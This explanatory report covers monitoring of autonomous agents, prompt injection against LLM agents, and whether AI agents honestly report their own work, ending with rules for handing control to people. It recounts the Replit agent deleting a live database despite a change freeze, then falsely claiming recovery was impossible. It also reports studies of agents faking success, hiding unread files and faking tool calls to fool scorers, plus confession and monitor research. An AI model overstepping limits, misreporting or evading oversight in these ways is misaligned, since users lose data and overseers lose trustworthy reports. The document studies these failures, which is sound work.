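The participants had to notice the pilot's failures themselves. An automatic monitor could watch for them instead, but if failures are rare, most of its alarms may be false. The share of alarms that are real is

P(failure | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is how often failures occur, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, and f is the share of sound missions in which it raises an alarm anyway.

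When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it detects nearly every failure. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of every 200 missions. In 10,000 missions there are 50 failures, and a monitor that detects 95 percent of them catches about 48. If it also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the 9,950 missions without a failure, that adds about 498 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent raises this share to about 49 percent.

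| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 48 | 2 or 3 | 498 | 9% |
| Better sensor: 95% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 48 | 2 or 3 | 50 | 49% |
| Original sensor, stricter threshold: 76% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 38 | 12 | 50 | 43% |

As the last row shows, a designer who can't improve the sensor can still get rid of most false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but the monitor will then miss more failures. The 76 percent figure is based on the assumption that the sensor's readings follow bell curves of the same width in sound and faulty missions. Uber made a similar trade-off in Tempe with its one-second pause before braking.

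An alarm that is usually false can still be worth checking. Suppose an undetected failure would lose the team an hour. An alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real then justifies a check of up to about five minutes, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. Abandoning the mission isn't worthwhile if it would lose 40 minutes. Even if the alarm had a 49 percent chance of being real, the expected saving would be only 29 minutes. The absence of an alarm is also informative, because with the original monitor it lowers the chance of a failure from 0.5 percent to about 0.03 percent.

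False alarms can make people trust a monitor less even when it is silent, although its silence may still be accurate. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. An aid prone to false alarms reduced overall performance more than one prone to misses. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, since people learned to watch the system themselves. False alarms reduced compliance and also affected reliance.

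One way to reduce this problem is to replace the single alarm with graded warnings, a mild one when a failure is possible and a stronger one when it is likely. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), using colors or spoken words to show how likely a problem was. Participants did a tracking task while judging a set of numbers. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. In the drone example, a mild warning could prompt the two-minute check, and only a strong one would lead the team to consider abandoning the mission.

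Designers can also combine two monitors. If each detects 95 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 5 percent of sound missions, and their errors are independent, both raise an alarm in 90 percent of failures but in only 0.25 percent of sound missions. About 64 percent of these double alarms are real. If only one monitor raises an alarm, the two results cancel out and the chance of failure returns to the initial 0.5 percent. These figures don't hold if the monitors share a source of error, such as a broken altimeter that makes both wrong in the same way.

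### When "all is well" carries no weight

An attacker who compromises an agent may also control what it reports. A report is evidence that the agent is healthy only if a compromised agent would be less likely to send it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone has hijacked a drone. A healthy drone would report "on course" 99 percent of the time, and a hijacked one would always report it. After reading "on course", the operator should still put the chance of a hijacking at about 10 percent, and asking the drone ten more times won't help.

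Suppose a tracker outside the attacker's control also shows the drone on course. If the tracker shows this in 95 percent of normal flights but only 5 percent of hijackings, the chance of a hijacking falls to about 0.6 percent. The tracker's report is more valuable because the attacker can't write it. In the experiment, the pilot's denial should likewise have counted for little compared with the drone's position and heading.

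An agent's warning that something is wrong is more credible than its assurance that it is working properly, because an attacker usually wants to stay hidden. But an attacker could send a false warning to make the team shut down a healthy agent. The team therefore needs to check either message against another source before trusting the agent or shutting it down.

*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes Sentinel, a monitor for drones that runs on a separate computer from the ground control system. It is meant for attacks that change a drone's route and falsify the operator's display at the same time, when studying the display more carefully would not help. Sentinel checks the control data for contradictions, estimates the likelihood of an attack and alerts the operator. As a first step, the system corrects the display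 to show where the drone is actually going.

The pilot then chooses a response, such as restoring the original flight plan, steering manually, landing the drone or calling in another drone. For some options, Sentinel predicts how much of the system will work afterwards and how many minutes the repair will take, with a margin of error. The pilot can test a repair before relying on it, or ignore the alert. Sentinel is only partly independent, though, because it relies on data the drone sends. Ground radar or a picture from another drone would provide a check that doesn't depend on the suspect drone.

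A separate monitor is of limited use if its user doesn't know how to respond. Kim and colleagues report that in their earlier work, operators without special preparation could not react in time to a detected attack or reliably choose a good remedy. A likely reason, given in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), is that military operators normally learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them.

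Kim and colleagues planned an experiment on how pilots respond to Sentinel, a monitor that warns of attacks. Six of the twelve scenarios include an attack, and Sentinel raises an alert in three of them. It also raises an alert in three of the six scenarios without an attack. Researchers could therefore compare how pilots react to correct alerts, false alerts and missed attacks. But an attack is equally likely with or without an alert, so pilots would lose nothing by learning to ignore Sentinel. The experiment therefore could not show how pilots would treat a monitor that is usually right.

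A simpler safeguard is a heartbeat, a short signal that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The team learns of a problem when the signal stops. In the earlier drone experiment, the synthetic pilot stopped responding in four missions. A heartbeat could have revealed this without anyone sending the pilot a message and waiting for an answer.

Heartbeats involve the same trade-off as other alarms. If an agent sends one every 10 seconds and the radio link loses 1 percent of them at random, an alarm that sounds after one missing signal would give about 86 false alarms a day. An alarm that sounds after three in a row would give only about three a year, but would take up to 30 seconds to detect a real failure. Radio links often lose several signals in a row, so the real number of false alarms would be higher. Heartbeats also don't show whether an agent's judgment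 is sound. An agent that has confused two bridges will keep sending them, and an agent under an attacker's control may do so too.

Teams also need a second channel that does not pass through the suspect agent. In the hijacking, participants succeeded by writing to the intelligence contact rather than arguing with the pilot. The second channel has to be separate from the first. If a backup radio runs on the same computer as the main radio, a single fault or attack can disable both.

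Finally, teammates can check one another's information. In the flood search, the agent might report that a drone is over the bridge while a boat crew there can't see it. The crew can tell something is wrong without knowing how drones work, but only if it knows where the drone should be. Participants in the simulator seem to have wanted such a check. McNeese and colleagues report that participants rated their wish for a good way to monitor the pilot at 4.18 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.30 for their human teammate.

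### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Agents based on language models can be compromised by what they read. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page, email or file. The agent receives both its user's request and the outside material as text, and may wrongly treat a sentence in the material as an instruction to follow. The attack can work without breaking the agent's software, so a heartbeat or an ordinary fault check would show nothing unusual.

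Unlike the hijacked pilot in the simulator, a language model may recognize the attempt and tell its user. But resisting an instruction and reporting it are separate abilities. Suppose an agent summarizing 40 emails ignores an instruction hidden in one of them and writes a correct summary. Its own task is safe, but if it doesn't tell the user about the instruction, the user may pass the same email to another agent that is easier to fool.

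Tests of prompt injection can miss whether an agent reports an attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker's goal is achieved. An agent that silently ignores the hostile text can get the same score as one that also warns the user. To measure reporting, researchers would have to count how often the agent warns its user about real attempts and how often it warns about harmless text.

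False warnings matter here for the same reason as with drones. If 1 in 1,000 documents contains a hostile instruction, and an agent flags 95 percent of those documents and 0.5 percent of harmless ones, only about 16 percent of its warnings are correct. Users who find that most warnings are false may start to dismiss them, much as users of Claude Code came to approve requests without reading them closely.

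Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code includes two checks outside the agent. A scanner checks files, web pages and other material before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. This warning goes to the agent, so the user may still depend on the agent to pass it on. A separate model checks risky actions. It receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Hostile text therefore can't reach this model directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

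When a document contains a hidden instruction to an agent, a useful warning to the user would name the document, describe the instruction, and list what the agent has done since reading it. The user can then remove the document and inspect those actions. If the agent may have followed the instruction, the list should come from a log that the agent cannot edit.

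## Do AI agents report their own errors truthfully?

Agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work even when nobody has attacked them, so a log that they cannot edit is useful. Researchers use the term "self-report" for an agent's account of what it did, including its errors and any instructions it broke. A widely reported case from 2025 shows that a self-report can contain both true and false statements.

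### The Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose software turns plain-language requests into working programs. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order many times, including eleven times in capital letters.

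Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorized commands. This was accurate, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, claiming that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin says that the rollback worked. The agent said it deleted the data because it had panicked when database queries came back empty, but nobody has been able to check this.

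The false claim about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also undoes database changes. But SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have stated a guess as fact. Replit later gave the agent access to the documentation. It also separated development databases from live ones, which protects the live data regardless of what the agent says.

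Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, but The Register describes this as a separate error, so it isn't evidence of a cover-up.

An agent may give a false report because it did not notice the error, because it cannot tell why it acted as it did, or because its training rewarded it for looking successful. The claim about recovery may be an example of the first cause, and the talk of panic may be an example of the second. Each cause needs a different remedy. Documentation can help an agent that doesn't know about rollbacks, but it won't help one that has learned to present unfinished work as finished.

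### Errors the agent does not notice

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 16,118 episodes, a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 22.58 percent of these involved an inaccurate self-report. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded when the work was partial or unchecked, and the developer replied that the claim was wrong. In almost half of these cases, the conversation did not reveal why the agent had misreported its work.

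Agents rarely caught such problems themselves. About 9 percent of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3 percent the agent corrected itself. Self-correction rose to about 20 percent for malformed commands, which usually produce an error message straight away. This suggests that agents correct themselves more often when their tools show them the error, although a malformed command may also be easier to fix than a misunderstood request.

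These figures exclude every false report that developers believed. They also don't measure how often agents report inaccurately overall, since the 22.58 percent is a share of episodes that had already gone wrong. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of their objections. Tang and colleagues suspect that training favors code that passes tests, which is easier to measure than honest reporting.

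Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of the system. In one test, agents handled simulated customer-service requests. Some failures were false successes, where the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund when the database had no record of one. False successes made up 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks.

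In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. A customer who replies that the phone still has no signal gives the agent information it would otherwise lack and makes a false claim harder to sustain. Advani regards this as a promising but unproven defense, because only one of the three settings worked this way and it differed from the others in other respects too. A team could still apply the idea with little effort by having the agent read the database again after a refund and report what it finds.

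### Can an agent tell why it acted?

An agent can often reconstruct what it did from its record of commands, as a person reading the record could, but the record may not show why the agent did it. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people explain their mistakes, and in that text, people who destroy something important often say they panicked. A model that deleted important data could therefore say it panicked without having any access to what led to the deletion.

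In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's self-description as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state internally before putting it into words, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

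To test this, Lindsey altered models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations for a passage in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison passage, which left a pattern associated with capitals. He then added this pattern to a model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting before the pattern had affected its writing, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words.

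Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey chose the best place and strength for the injection. The other models he tested did worse. Even in successful trials, the models added details they may have made up, such as a claim that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

In another experiment, which comes closer to the question of why an agent acted, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant to write the word. The model was evidently consulting its earlier internal state, which is a real form of introspection, but it also claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had inserted.

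*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the injection test on an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. When the researchers simply asked whether someone had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Better prompts greatly improved detection. The model therefore had information about its state that it did not report in response to the simple question, so the usefulness of a self-report can depend on how the question is worded.

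Both studies used artificial injections, and neither asked a model to explain a real mistake. The models Lindsey tested are more than a year old, and he thinks the ability may grow. For now, engineers would do better to treat an agent's stated motive as a hypothesis and test it. To check whether the Replit agent was reacting to empty query results, they could repeatedly give it empty results in a copy of the database and count how often it deletes something.

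### Training that rewards looking successful

Agents also make false claims about problems they have seen. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents commonly recognized the true state of a task but left out limitations they knew about or overstated what they had finished. They did this more often under pressure to report success. One agent misreported its progress when it faced a penalty for admitting that it had not changed some code. In the same situation without the pressure, it admitted that it had not delivered the work.

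Training could unintentionally encourage agents to hide their errors. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that had to forward an email with a return label but could not read the attachment. One told the user so. The other created a text file with the original file's name, sent it and reported that it had sent the label. This second agent got the higher score for completing the task. If developers trained agents on such scores, they would reinforce this kind of deception.

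A simple calculation shows when a false claim pays. Suppose a grader gives full marks to a review that claims to be complete, unless it notices skipped files, in which case it gives nothing. It gives partial credit r to a review that admits being incomplete. If the grader notices skipped files with probability s, the false claim earns more on average whenever

1 − s > r

If a grader notices gaps in an agent's work 20 percent of the time and gives half marks for admitting them, falsely claiming the work is complete scores 0.8 out of 1 on average, while an honest report scores 0.5. Developers can make honesty score higher by catching more gaps or giving more credit for admitting them.

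Language models may be poor at detecting when an agent falsely claims success. Advani tested five models as judges, with five kinds of prompt, to see whether they could tell false successes from real ones. Even when the judge had the full task specification, the best AUROC in the customer-service tasks was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Judges took confident closing words as a sign that the work was done. A simple classifier trained on word counts reached 0.83, so the text did contain useful clues.

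### How often agents claim work they have not done

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report their work truthfully when their tools function and nothing pressures them to lie. They gave twelve current models five review tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. The files fit within every model's memory, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs.

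A partial review can be perfectly reasonable if the agent discloses it. In these reviews, agents usually did not.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Said nothing about it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok 4.6 misled the user in 76 percent of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59 percent for Claude Opus 5. These figures count both explicit false claims and silence. A test that counted only explicit false claims would make Grok 4.6 look by far the most honest of these models.

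On such tasks, an agent's claim to have reviewed every file is also weak evidence that it did. Agents read something from every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409, so at most 47 percent of their claims of a full review were true. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read something from every file.

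Delegating parts of the review to other agents, called subagents, led to more complete reviews but not to more honest reports. When the instructions required delegation, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of incomplete reviews, depending on the model. Some of these failures could be oversights, because an agent that assembles its subagents' findings may not know which files they skipped. More capable models weren't reliably more honest about incomplete work.

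Smyth and colleagues think training is a likely cause, but they did not test this. Graders may reward a convincing summary because they cannot see whether the work was done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing a task and claiming to finish it. In both cases, the problem would appear mainly on long or tedious tasks, which take much more effort to do than to report as done.

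The strongest support for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. Nobody ran the same reviews on models trained without the change, so this result doesn't prove that it failed. The reviews were also long but possible, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early.

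These rates don't apply to all work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review hard, and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have worsened that model's results. Zhang and colleagues' results are much more favorable for some of the same models. They ran nine models on everyday tasks with email, shopping and payments, adding pressures such as a tool that fails or a message that threatens to replace the agent. GPT-6 Astra gave few deceptive reports. Claude Opus 5 gave none in the runs the judging model could classify. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. In one task, it ran out of permitted queries without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all.

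Zhang and colleagues require evidence that a report contradicts the record, or that the agent already knew about a problem it left out or played down, while Smyth and colleagues count any undisclosed gap. The failures in the two studies may also differ in how easily the agent can notice them. A failed email produces an error message, but an unopened file leaves no trace unless the agent keeps a list. If ease of noticing explains the difference between the studies, agents could be trustworthy about errors that their tools flag and much less so about work they never started.

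Older models often hid even visible failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) disabled the tools that eleven models needed to read a file. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of not reporting this, at 27.5 percent of cases, and Kimi-k2 had the highest, at 97.5 percent. Some agents invented a file and presented it as a download. Prompts discouraging this helped only a little. Strict output formats made the problem worse, perhaps because an agent that can only answer A, B, C or D cannot report that the file would not open. Designers can at least add a field for reporting such failures.

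### How confessions work

If training rewards agents for looking successful, one remedy is to reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this idea, which the company tested on GPT-5 Thinking.

The model first answers the user's request as usual. During training, graders score this answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities. A system message then asks for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every stated or implied instruction and goal that its answer should have met. For each, it reports whether the answer complied and gives evidence. It also lists anything it was unsure about and difficult judgment calls.

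A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, checking whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are included. This score does not change the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it. If admitting this lowered the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to hide the cheating.

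In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the trained model on sets of tasks that differed from those in its training and were designed to provoke misbehavior. The tasks covered scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), exploiting flaws in a grader, breaking instructions and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases.

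That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show what share of breaches the model hid. The model hid about 9 percent of its breaches if it broke instructions half the time, but 44 percent if it broke them only a tenth of the time. The lower percentage is more plausible because the tests were designed to provoke breaches, but the average doesn't show how often the model committed them.

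In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which scored higher even as a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Its confessions improved over the same period, until it admitted nearly 100 percent of its breaches of word-count rules. However, such breaches are unusually easy to confirm once someone points them out.

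Confessions do not make the answers more honest, so they help only if a product requests them and shows them to the user or to someone who checks the agent's work.

### Training agents to call a reporting tool

When an agent confesses after finishing its work, the damage may already be done. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they covertly acted against their user. The researchers collected about 400 pairs of contrasting examples for each model, inserted a call to the tool beside every step of the misbehavior, and trained the model to imitate the resulting examples. They did not try to change the model's goals or make it honest in general.

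The tests covered 15 settings that were not part of the training. For GPT-4.1, the share of runs in which misbehavior succeeded and went undetected fell from 56 to 6 percent. Two other models also improved, and false reports in harmless runs were close to zero. The training examples all showed agents that were told to misbehave, but the trained agents also reported misbehavior that nobody had asked for, and did so more often when they had seen more examples.

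A separate model monitoring the agent caught different cases. When set to raise false alarms in 5 percent of harmless runs, it missed 38 to 46 percent of the misbehavior that the agents reported themselves. Outside monitors did well when a single action looked suspicious, while self-reports were more useful when each step looked normal. All three models that Lee and colleagues trained are now old, so it is unclear how well self-reporting would carry over to stronger ones.

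### Could the report itself be deceptive?

The obvious objection is that a model that can deceive in its work can also deceive in its report about the work. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) reply that lying may be the better strategy in one place and the worse strategy in the other. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a model has a 10 percent chance of solving it and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader pays better. In the confession, the model can claim that it solved the problem honestly, which might again succeed half the time. Or it can show exactly how it tricked the grader, which is easy to write and easy to confirm. Honesty earns more if

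v > h

where v is the chance that the judge accepts a true confession and h is the chance that it accepts a false one. The judge can therefore be imperfect, as in the experiment with word counts.

This argument concerns what training rewards, and a model could still learn to confess only when it seems to be in training or under test. Barak and colleagues respond that confession training doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether the model misbehaved. Developers could therefore add it to all of a model's ordinary training tasks instead of a few special ones, which would leave fewer situations in which confessing seems out of place. Barak and colleagues haven't yet shown that this works at full scale.

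OpenAI reports that almost all the breaches models failed to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realized its mistake. Models confessed intentional misbehavior more reliably, since a model has to know about a breach to report it. This suggests that few of the missed confessions were lies, but that conclusion depends partly on the researchers' ability to distinguish lying from confusion, because a model that hid its knowledge perfectly would also look confused.

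An agent's honest mistake can do as much harm as a lie to a team that depends on it. If the Replit agent believed that a rollback was impossible, it would probably have repeated this in a confession. Confessions therefore help more with agents trained to look successful than with agents that don't notice their errors. Catching unnoticed errors still requires other evidence, such as documentation or a customer who can check the result.

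Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a newer round of training and found that it usually became more likely to admit that bad behavior had broken an instruction. It seemed to get worse in a test for deliberate underperformance. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to keep its score down. Even with training, a model may report its actions more readily than its reasons for them.

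A confession may also leave out problems that its format doesn't cover. The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal them because nobody limits what it covers. In early comparisons, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, although some of those tests looked for hidden influences on an answer, not for wrongdoing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, which makes reports that don't depend on readable reasoning more valuable. Confessions still worked in OpenAI's tests when the model wrote no reasoning.

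Lee and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that reporting can become a habit that is hard for a model to suppress, even if its goals have not changed. To test this, they repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to defeat each defense. No single defense, including the reporting tool, fully withstood these rewrites. Combining self-reports with an outside monitor worked best, because instructions that defeated one usually did not defeat the other.

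Both a monitor and a confession judge need an accurate record of what the agent did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to do well on a test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated. Smyth and colleagues recount that the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A judge that accepted such a transcript could mark a false confession as honest.

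## How should a report change who decides?

A team with an accurate report still has to decide what to do about it. If the agent in the flood search reports that it can no longer tell people from chimneys, the operator can look at the pictures herself, let the agent carry on or call the drones back. Each choice assigns authority differently, and the best one depends on how well the operator and the agent would each do the job and how much time is left.

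### Levels of automation and their critics

Researchers usually describe a machine's share of authority as a level of automation. Mirsky and colleagues give as the standard example a ten-level scale, which runs from a person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. They add that a machine can have different levels of authority for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it. For example, a drone agent might take pictures on its own, suggest which shapes are people and leave the operator to send a boat.

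The National Academies summarize a long dispute about these scales. Critics, including Dekker and Woods (2002), the Defense Science Board (2012) and Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), object that the levels lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. On the last point, they argue that moving a task between people and machines changes the work itself. In Tempe, for example, the safety driver's job changed from driving to watching for rare failures.

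David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied separately in 2018. They argue that levels give vague words such as "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning and let researchers test systematically how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. They also say that levels can change during a task, and that designers have to decide how much authority to give a machine, whatever terms they use.

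The reply deals well with the complaint about fixed divisions. On interchangeability, the best defense is that experiments with levels show that people do change when a machine takes over. In the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves results while all goes well, but makes people more dependent on it and can leave them worse off when it fails. Endsley also describes a conundrum in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to take over. Intermediate levels keep people better informed than full automation does, but usually not by enough to solve the problem. A level is therefore a useful label for an experiment, but a designer can't tell from it whether the person could step in.

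Adjustable autonomy means that authority can move between the person and the machine during a task. In some systems the machine changes the level of autonomy, for instance when the person's performance drops or a critical event occurs. One such system in US fighter aircraft takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. It has saved several lives, but it may also make pilots complacent. In other systems the person changes the level. Calhoun's 2021 review, which the National Academies cite, found that performance was generally better and workload lower when the person made the change, and that people preferred this, but there are few studies. People who choose the level can prepare for the change, but they may be too busy to make it, as a pilot about to hit the ground would be.

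### A rule for handing over

Whoever makes the change, the basic comparison is the same. An agent should hand over a decision to a person if

(p_H − p_A) × L > D

where p_H is the person's chance of success, p_A is the agent's, L is the loss from failure and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose that a failure would cost 100, the person would succeed 90 percent of the time and the agent 70 percent, and the delay costs 5. Handing over avoids an expected loss of (0.9 − 0.7) × 100 = 20, so it is worth the delay.

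Now suppose the person has too little time to understand the situation, and their chance of success falls to 50 percent. Handing over would be worse than carrying on, but carrying on would still fail 30 percent of the time, so the agent should try to reach a safe state, for example by pulling over or landing the drone. The table uses an assumed loss of 20 for reaching a safe state, including any remaining risk.

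| Option | Expected cost if the person has time to understand | Expected cost if the person must act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carries on | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 30 |
| Agent hands over | 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15 | 0.5 × 100 + 5 = 55 |
| Agent seeks a safe state | 20 | 20 |

With these numbers, handing over is better than carrying on if the person's chance of success is above 75 percent, and better than stopping if it is above 85 percent. A designer who compares only the person and the agent would have the agent hand over between 75 and 85 percent, when stopping would be better.

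Reports change the estimates of p_A and p_H. A report of a frozen camera lowers p_A, and an operator's message that she is guiding a boat crew lowers p_H. Calibration also matters, because an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time but estimates its success rate at 90 percent would find no benefit in handing over to this person and would keep control. The rule also assumes that somebody knows p_H, which is often harder to estimate than p_A.

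### How much time does a driver need?

In a car, the person's chance of success, p_H, depends heavily on the time budget, which is the time between the request to take over and the moment the driver has to act. Response time is how long the driver takes to resume control, and quality of control is how well the driver then steers and brakes. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane, so a designer who measures only response time will overestimate p_H.

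Earlier in the Tempe trip, the driver had taken control three seconds after an alert. If the car had sounded another alert 5.2 seconds before impact, when it began having trouble classifying Herzberg, and the driver had reacted as quickly, she would have had control with about 2.2 seconds left. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late for a handover.

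One routine takeover is weak evidence of how a driver would handle an emergency. The driver didn't have to find a pedestrian the first time, and how fast she took the wheel doesn't show how well she would have used it. Still, the calculation shows that a car can't wait until it is sure of an emergency before it involves the driver, although earlier requests cause more false alarms.

A request for the driver to take the wheel must also help them notice the hazard and understand the situation. According to the National Academies, people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the center of their vision. A clearer display helps only once they are looking at it, so a car could begin with a sound and then show where the hazard is. The National Academies also call for research into how people can quickly understand the situation again, since those who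 have handed over a whole function for a while are likely to have lost track of it. They may also have lost some of the skill because they have had less practice.

The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down. At 39 mph it covers 70 meters in about 4 seconds, and at 20 mph in about 8. Slowing down does little harm if the hazard turns out to be a plastic bag, and gives the driver longer to understand it if it is a person.

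### Chains of transfers

A single handover fails if the person doesn't respond. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) draws this lesson from Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had an assistant, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday often lacked information about its user's location and intentions. It could ask, but the user wouldn't have wanted constant questions.

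At first, Friday learned from examples which decisions to make and which to leave to its user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This caused new problems. One Friday canceled the group's weekly meeting because its user hadn't answered in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It had learned its rule correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everybody else.

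Scerri and colleagues solved this by planning several moves in advance. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of transfers of the decision, with changes to the team's arrangements in between to allow more time. H means giving the decision to the human, A means the agent decides, and D means a change such as postponing the meeting. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides itself if none comes. Under HDA, it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides itself if there is still no answer.

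To compare strategies, they calculate the expected value of each. For a strategy that gives the human until time T and then lets the agent decide, it is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here P(t) describes how likely the human is to respond at time t, and F(T) is the chance of a response by time T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the team's loss from waiting until t. The first part of the formula covers cases where the human responds in time, and the second covers the rest.

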